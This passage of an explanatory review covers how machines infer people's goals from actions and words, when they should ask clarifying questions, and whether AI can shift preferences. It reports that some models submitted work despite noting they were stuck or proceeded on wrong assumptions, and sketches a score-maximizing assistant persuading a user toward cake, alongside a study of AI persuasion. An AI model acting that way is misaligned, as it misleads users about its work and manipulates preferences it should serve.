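Her moves leave yellow and red in contention, and her request leaves yellow and blue. Only yellow fits both.

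CLIPS does not count the robot's own actions as evidence of the player's goal. Otherwise, a robot that had not moved yet might conclude that the player wants a gem she can reach without help. After estimating how likely each gem is to be the goal, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, so it can help before it is sure which gem she wants. When a player asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems she might want.

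Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 of these problems and gave 100 people 15 each. They also tested versions of CLIPS that used only the words or only the moves, a literal system that carried out the request as efficiently as possible, and GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that can take in images.

| | Probability given to the right gem | Share of chosen help that was right | Correlation with people's judgments of the goal |
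|---|---|---|---|
| People | .67 | .83 | – |
| CLIPS | .74 | .97 | .93 |
| Words only | .55 | .90 | .74 |
| Moves only | .31 | .43 | .15 |
| Literal system | – | .65 | – |
| GPT-4V | .29 | .39 | .10 |

Guessing among four gems would score .25, and nobody could score 1 because some problems leave more than one gem plausible. The researchers had set the goals, so they could measure accuracy as well as agreement with people. CLIPS was somewhat more accurate than the average person. Using both words and moves also let it reach the goal sooner. The robot and a simulated player needed plans 26% longer when the robot had only the words, and 68% longer when it had only the moves.

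The pattern was similar in 25 household problems with 6 to 12 possible goals. In one, a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. CLIPS gave the right goal a probability of .63 on average, compared with .37 from words alone and .25 from actions alone.

These figures don't measure how much words add in ordinary life, because the researchers designed the problems to vary how much the actions and the instructions revealed. CLIPS also started with a short list of goals and assumed that the player plans sensibly and talks about her real plan. These normative assumptions suit a game about gems, but a player who wanted one gem and kept giving in to temptation and going after another would probably mislead CLIPS.

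### When the instruction and the demonstration are both vague

A person can use words to tell a robot which parts of a demonstration matter, much as messages showed learners which features mattered in Sumers and colleagues' game. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used instructions this way to teach a robot arm to hand over a coffee mug. The robot represents the scene with 19 numbers for the position and rotation of its hand, a table, a laptop and a person. If someone guides the arm in a curve around the laptop, she may want it to avoid the laptop, stay near the person or just move in curves.

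If she also says "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of the 19 numbers matter, here those for the hand and the laptop. During training, the researchers randomly change each of the other numbers and penalize the reward function if its output changes. The reward function therefore learns to ignore numbers that only happened to vary with the person's wishes. Deleting those numbers instead would have lost any that the language model had wrongly marked as irrelevant.

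If she only says "Stay away", her demonstration helps clarify what she means. A language model compares her route with the shortest path between the same two points and looks for a command that would explain the difference. If the route swerves around the laptop, she probably meant "Stay away from the laptop". Infants reason about the jumping ball in a similar way, by looking for a reason for its detour.

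Hwang and colleagues report that their method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that learned from language and demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. In their simulations, the instructions described the same preferences that defined the true reward, so the results don't show how the method would handle someone whose words and actions conflict.

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, tried to infer intentions without instructions. Their system watches one to three demonstrations, and a model that handles both images and text generates possible intentions, written as short computer programs. A planner then scores each intention by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the person had held it. For example, if someone keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, she probably meant to, because few of the easy ways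 to move a mug would keep it upright by accident.

In a simulated world of colored blocks, the system had to infer tasks such as putting the largest triangle in the top right corner and the other triangles in the bottom left. On tasks about where things go, it succeeded in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. On tasks that also involved counting or conditions, it succeeded 24% of the time after three demonstrations. People who watched the demonstrations also often misidentified the task.

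With a real robot arm, the system identified the intention in three of four long tasks after a single demonstration. Two more demonstrations didn't help with the fourth, but they raised the success rate of its plans in new scenes from 42% to 57%. We can't tell how much an instruction adds by comparing this system's scores with the mug-handing robot's, because the tasks were different, but a single sentence could have stated any of these intentions.

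General-purpose language models can process both instructions and conduct, but they don't necessarily combine them well. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, used 400 written household scenes in which a person does several things and then makes a request. Prompted to work out the person's goal before acting, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right object 81% of the time when the request was literal. Its accuracy fell to 18% when it had to infer the goal from earlier actions, and to 8% when it also had to consider why the person had chosen those words. Adding generated descriptions and pictures of each step made no reliable difference. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

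### Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher

A system that reasons about why someone chose an action or a sentence can be wrong about how people choose. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) had 60 people decide where to leave keys so that someone else could tell which door each one opened. The predictions of a model in which people balance convenience against clarity correlated with their choices at .95, compared with .32 for a model in which people care only about convenience. But in one layout, some people left the key in the most convenient place, which the better model did not predict.

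Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse, taking ordinary conduct for teaching or taking teaching for ordinary conduct. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may cross the grass. This is the same problem that the newcomer faced with the two paths to the library, and she became overconfident when she took an ordinary walker for a guide. Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never the less costly one, in any task where person and learner share the same payoff, such as the accuracy of what the learner infers. The proof has three steps:

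- With a teacher, a learner who expects teaching does at least as well as one who expects ordinary conduct, because its way of learning is the best response to a teacher.
- With a learner who expects ordinary conduct, a teacher does at least as well as an ordinary person, because the teacher chooses actions to help exactly this learner.
- With an ordinary person, a learner who expects ordinary conduct does at least as well as one who expects teaching, again because its way of learning is the best response.

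A learner who mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person does at least as well as one who mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher. This assumes that people who try to teach don't make things worse, but some do.

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on routes from Ho and colleagues' experiment with colored tiles, in which some people played only for points and others also showed a partner which colors were safe. As the proof predicts, expecting teaching from people who were only playing was a worse mistake than expecting ordinary conduct from people who were teaching. The learner that expected ordinary conduct did slightly better even with people who were teaching, although that difference could be due to chance.

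One reason is that not everyone told to teach does so. The model of teaching described only 70% of these people better than the model of ordinary conduct did. In simulations where 70% of people taught and the rest just played, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, for the learner that expected teaching and hardly changed for the other. The first learner was still more accurate, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

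The test may have overstated how well the learner built to expect ordinary conduct performed, because that learner could not give any color a positive value, however often people circled on it. The program in Ho and colleagues' study had the same limitation.

Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people's behavior better can lead to worse inferences about what they want. The following example uses the same numbers as theirs. Three people want fruit, but one of them takes yogurt instead. Six want cake, but two of them take yogurt instead. Model A correctly predicts that a third of each group takes yogurt. Model B differs only in wrongly predicting that two thirds of the people who want cake take yogurt. Model A gives the nine choices four times the probability that model B does. But if a learner initially considers cake and fruit equally popular and then sees someone take yogurt,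 it will be undecided under model A and 67% sure that the person wants cake under model B. Model B leads to the better inference, since two of the three people who took yogurt wanted cake.

However, model B does better only because its error offsets another one. The learner doesn't know that twice as many people want cake as want fruit. If it did, it would infer 67% from model A and do better than with model B. Real learners rarely know how common each goal is, so improving one part of a model may expose an error in another.

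### Reading too much into what a speaker leaves out

Machines can make a similar mistake with speech if they assume that a speaker who leaves out a detail expects them to fill it in. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a block-building task. A speaker might ask for a stack of three green blocks and then for a yellow stack beside it, without saying how high it should be. Other instructions leave out the color. The natural guess is that the missing detail matches the stack just built. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out details only when this guess was right. The other, Literal Lisa, also left them out when it was wrong, as it was for eight of her 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the builder saw what the speaker had meant.

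Three language models released in 2025 followed complete instructions correctly more than 95% of the time. The table shows how often they relied on context when instructions were incomplete, and how many questions they asked in a second version of the task.

| | Relied on context with Pia | Relied on context with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 8.50 | 9.50 |
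| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 11.75 | 12.00 |

Relying on context with Lisa was reasonable, since it gave the right answer a third of the time and her instructions offered no better guess. But a builder who had noticed her habits should have become less confident. On a four-point scale, GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, Gemini 0.28 and Claude 0.1. People showed a larger difference than any of the models.

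In the second version, a correct structure earned ten points, a wrong one lost ten, and each question lost five. Asking was worthwhile only when the builder was less than 75% sure, so the best strategy was to question Lisa and trust Pia. None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 hardly asked anything and got 73.1% of structures right. Gemini got 85.6% right and Claude 89.4%, but both asked Pia almost as many questions as they asked Lisa.

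People adapted more to the speaker. In an earlier experiment with the same instructions, 40 participants asked at least one question. They asked in 37.1% of trials with the literal speaker and 27.5% with the pragmatic one, even though nobody answered. The comparison is rough because another 40 participants never asked anything, and those who did had no points at stake.

The models could have learned Lisa's habits because they were given the right answer after every trial, but nobody can give a machine the right answer about what Ana wants for lunch. The machine could learn how Ana talks by helping her with tasks where it can check the result, such as fetching a particular book. But it would then have to assume that she talks about her own wishes in the same way.

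## When should a machine ask, and what do the answers leave unsettled?

A machine that buys Ana's lunch could simply ask what she wants. But every question takes some of her time, and a machine that asked about everything would be more trouble than fetching lunch herself. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply an old rule from decision theory to this problem. A question is worth as much as the machine expects the answer to improve its later choice:

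Value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − (value of the best action now)

The sum runs over the possible answers. The machine should ask only if the result is greater than the cost of interrupting.

### Fruit, cake and the cost of asking

Suppose the machine assigns a 70% probability to Ana wanting fruit and 30% to her wanting cake. The right lunch is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. If the machine brings fruit without asking, it scores 7 points on average. If it asks and Ana always answers correctly, it scores 10, so asking adds 3 points on average. The machine should ask if interrupting her subtracts 1 point, perhaps because she is standing idle in a queue, but not if it subtracts 4 because she is in a meeting.

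If her answers are right only 80% of the time, asking is worth 1 point. If they are right only 70% of the time, asking is worth nothing, even though the answer still carries information. If she says "fruit", the machine becomes about 84% sure she wants fruit and brings it. If she says "cake", the machine is undecided and fruit is still as good a choice as cake, so neither answer would lead to a better lunch. To know how often she is right, the machine needs an assumption about her as a speaker, just as her colleague did.

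An answer is also worth more when the stakes are higher. If the right choice were worth 100 points, a perfectly reliable answer would be worth 30. Dong and colleagues tested this by having language models play a guessing game in which correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and correctly guessing a medical diagnosis earned 10. The models estimated the probabilities themselves. The table compares the rule with the best of several simpler policies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence reaches 90%.

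| Cost per question | Score with the rule | Score with the best simpler policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

These scores are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison favors the simpler policies, because the researchers chose the best settings for each cost afterward. Still, at the highest cost the model would have done better by never asking. A machine with accurate probabilities would not lose on average by following the rule, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

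### A game in which only the human knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game that gives a robot a reason to seek information without anyone programming it to be curious. A human and a robot act together, and both receive the human's reward. The human knows the reward function, but the robot has only a probability for each candidate. Both can therefore get more reward if the robot learns what the human wants, which gives the human a reason to teach it.

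In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ points to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If all values of θ are equally likely, a robot that has seen nothing should make 50 of each item, which is worth 50 points. A robot that could ask for the exact value of θ would make 90 of the better item unless the two were nearly equal in value, and could expect about 67.8 points, so asking would be worth 17.8 points. But if the robot first sees the human make two staples, and she was simply making what she likes best, it can make 90 staples and expect 67.5 points. Asking is then worth only about 0.3 points, because the robot has already learned nearly everything that matters to its choice by watching.

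What the robot makes next affects her choice only if she is almost indifferent. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and two of them are worth 1.02 points to her, compared with 1 point for one of each. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9 points. If she makes one of each and the robot interprets this correctly, it will make 50 of each, worth 50 points. She gives up 0.02 points to gain 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that doing what she likes best is not always the best way to teach the robot. People in Ho and colleagues' experiments looped around on safe tiles for the same reason.

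In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve such games, which also let them drop the assumption that the human is fully rational. Their method relies on the human knowing the reward function, which never changes in the original game. These assumptions cause no problems in the paperclip example, but they leave out people who don't know what they want and people whose wants change during the conversation.

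### A robot that asks about sauce

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system that helps a person cook. The person says something vague, such as "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast", and begins to fetch ingredients. A language model suggests dishes based on both the words and the actions, and scores how well each one fits. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and picks an action that would help with the likely dishes. For example, if the person has fetched oats and fruit, the robot might ask whether she wants something warm or chilled, which would distinguish oatmeal from a parfait.

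BALI measures its uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each dish. It asks when

H > C × log n

Here n is the number of plausible dishes and C is the cost of interrupting. C is highest just after a question, then falls steadily to a minimum. If four dishes are equally likely, H equals log 4, so the robot asks once C is below 1. If one dish has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each, the robot waits until C falls below about 0.68. It then picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most.

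Ghose and colleagues describe BALI's rule as asking when the expected information outweighs the burden of asking. But the rule compares that burden with how uncertain the robot is, not with how much an answer would improve the robot's next action. BALI could therefore interrupt someone to ask about sauce even when the next step is to boil water whatever the answer.

The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions, averaging about 23 steps each. The robot did not know that only 30 recipes were possible. They compared BALI with a language model that chose each action directly, with a version that ignored words, and with GOOD, an earlier method that infers goals from dialogue alone.

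| | Top guess right | Right dish among top three | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| Large language model | 45.4% | 74.9% | 11.4 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

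Most of the reduction in wasted steps came before the robot asked anything. Questions made it much better at identifying the dish, but with the small model they saved less than one step per session, and BALI asked roughly two questions per session. Fetching a bowl helps with many dishes, so a robot can often be useful without knowing which one the person has in mind. Ghose and colleagues also report that with questions, the robot's last wrong guess came about 7% of the way through a session, which is hard to reconcile with its top guess being wrong more than a fifth of the time.

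Knowing the possible goals helped more than asking. When the robot had the list of 30 recipes, extra steps fell to 1.9 without questions and 1.6 with them. When it also had a collection of ways to make each recipe, they fell to 0.1 without questions and zero with them. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Three people from the research group also cooked with a real robot arm and mock ingredients. One was making a salad, and the robot asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl. It then helped correctly except for one step, but it needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation before each action.

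### Do language models ask when they should?

A language model has to notice that a request is ambiguous before it can ask a useful question. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film. Most models recognized 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, but when asked to answer, even the model that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of them.

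The models may have detected ambiguity less reliably than this suggests, because many also classified clear questions as ambiguous. Not asking is sometimes sensible. Someone who wants to know who played Annie may prefer a list of all the actresses to being asked which film. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compares people with language models, notes that people often leave a reference ambiguous for brevity when spelling it out wouldn't help with the task.

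Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested models on tasks they had to ask questions to solve. They took 300 database and software tasks that leading models could usually solve and put three to five gaps in each. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The models could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact only if asked about it. The table shows how many tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts.

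| | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops are steep partly because a model had to fill every gap to solve a task. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, it would ask about all four gaps in a typical task about 14% of the time. The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked about 23% of the gaps in the database tasks and tended to carry on confidently with a wrong assumption. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

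Other evidence also suggests that models ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark on which ten models did so, especially late in a conversation, and another on which agents tended to make up missing details. But *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which tested eight models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, found that they varied widely in how readily they handed a decision to a person. Anthropic reports, in a summary reposted by CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, that on the most complex tasks its coding agent Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. That figure doesn't show whether it stops at the right moments.

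Asking does help agents complete tasks when details are missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed key details from tasks that agents could otherwise do. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 47%, then rose to 78% when it could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 42% to 74%. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its attempts, and its rate rose from 44% to 65%.

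Pu and colleagues also varied how disruptive an interruption would seem. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and the answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points. When they told it that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It apparently dropped many of the less useful questions, in line with the value-of-information rule, but it also left out some that would have helped.

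Training can improve a model's judgment about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding questions that found a gap and penalizing irrelevant ones. The model got better at asking questions and solving tasks, and training on database tasks also helped it with software tasks. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models only told to ask either ask every time or ask questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. Both methods need someone to know the correct answer in advance, which is possible for pit stops but not for what Ana wants.

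### When a person has no answer yet

The simulated users in these studies always have an answer ready. Trinh and colleagues even rejected any gap without a single correct resolution. Real people often have no view until someone asks, and their answers may then depend on the question.

Suppose a machine asks 100 people whether they would like fruit or cake at next month's party. Thirty want fruit, thirty want cake, and forty haven't thought about it and pick whichever the machine mentions first. If it mentions fruit first, 70 people say fruit, although only 30 of them wanted it before the question. If it mentions cake first, 30 say fruit.

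The machine can detect this by changing the order at random. It can tell from the difference of 40 people how many have no settled view, but not who they are. To find out whether Ana is one of them, it could ask her again a week later with the order reversed. That doubles the number of questions, and she may remember her first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Letting her say that she doesn't mind avoids the second question, though some people will say so out of politeness. Dong and colleagues add that people should be free to decline a question.

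If Ana has no preference about lunch, a made-up answer does no harm because either dish will please her. A made-up answer matters more if the machine asks how to divide her savings among her relatives and acts on the first thing she says. The machine could help more by giving her time to think, but the value-of-information rule doesn't account for this because it treats her answer as evidence of a preference she already has.

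### The sauce nobody offered

In one of Ghose and colleagues' examples, the robot asks, "Do you want red or white sauce?" Someone who had hoped for pesto may just say "red". Suppose the robot gives red sauce a probability of 60% and white 40%, and the right sauce is worth 10 points. Asking this question is worth 4 points, because it raises the expected score from 6 to 10. The robot gives no probability to any other sauce, so it calculates the same value for "What sauce would you like?" Since an open question takes more effort to answer, the robot will always choose the closed one and never learn that the person wanted pesto.

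The robot would choose differently if it allowed that its list might be incomplete. Suppose it gives red sauce 48%, white sauce 32% and "something else" 20%. If people who want something else pick one of the two and are disappointed, the closed question raises the robot's expected score from 4.8 to 8 points. The open question raises it to 10, assuming the robot can make whatever they name. The open question is then better unless the penalty for asking it is over 2 points higher.

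But the robot can't get the figure of 20% from its list of sauces. It could count how often people reject every option, but only if it sometimes gives them the chance. Dong and colleagues' method uses preset actions and closed questions, so it can't discover a missing option. BALI does better, because its language model can add new dishes when the person's actions don't fit those already listed. If she picks up basil and pine nuts, the robot may add pesto without asking.

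Open questions also can't cover everything. Couples who asked each other about half of a set of opinions got no better at predicting the other half. Similarly, a machine could learn all about Ana's taste in sauces without learning whether she would mind if it threw away her old letters to make room for a pasta maker.

### When asking changes the answer

A machine can also influence the preference it is trying to measure. Suppose it scores 10 points for bringing Ana the lunch she asks for, but loses 1 point for the effort of bringing cake or 4 for fruit. If she is equally likely to ask for either, its expected score is 7.5. If it praises the cake first, and this raises the chance that she asks for cake to 80%, its expected score is 8.4. A machine designed to maximize this score would therefore persuade her, although it would learn no more about what she originally wanted.

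Current AI systems can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and then rate it again. Conversations with the AI shifted ratings by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The figure for elite debaters, who had helped choose the policies and been paid to research them, was 8.3 points.

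However, the AI was instructed to persuade, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a robot that asks about sauce makes no arguments. The experiments show that a machine could change people's answers if its design rewarded it for doing so, but they don't show that ordinary clarifying questions have this effect.

One possible safeguard is to keep the machine's messages short. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive a group of persuaders was. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its effect fell by 4.2 points. But it was still about as persuasive as debaters who had practiced against it, who shifted ratings by 9.7 points. Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to help even less, since earlier work they cite found that such labels did not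 make messages less persuasive. People also can't be relied on to notice when they are being misled. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05).

Checking Ana's answers against her behavior would not help much if the conversation had changed both. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity after the conversation. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something else. If a machine persuaded Ana to say she wanted cake and she then ate it happily, the machine might treat this as confirmation of her answer.

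Waiting works better. Five to ten months after the conversations about policies, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again. After about four and a half months, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on a new decision about donating. A machine could therefore ask again later before doing anything important. But a household assistant talks to its owner every day and could renew its influence each time, and some decisions can't wait months.

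A machine could also record what Ana wants before it explains anything, as the researchers did with their first rating, so that it can detect whether her answer changes. But some changes are improvements. If Ana asks for the fruit salad and the machine tells her it contains strawberries, which she is allergic to, she will ask for something else, and the machine should act on her new answer. If it spends ten minutes praising the cake and she changes her mind, her earlier answer may be the better guide. The machine can't distinguish these cases from her two answers alone, so it also needs a normative assumption about which kinds of influence reveal what a person wants and which replace it.
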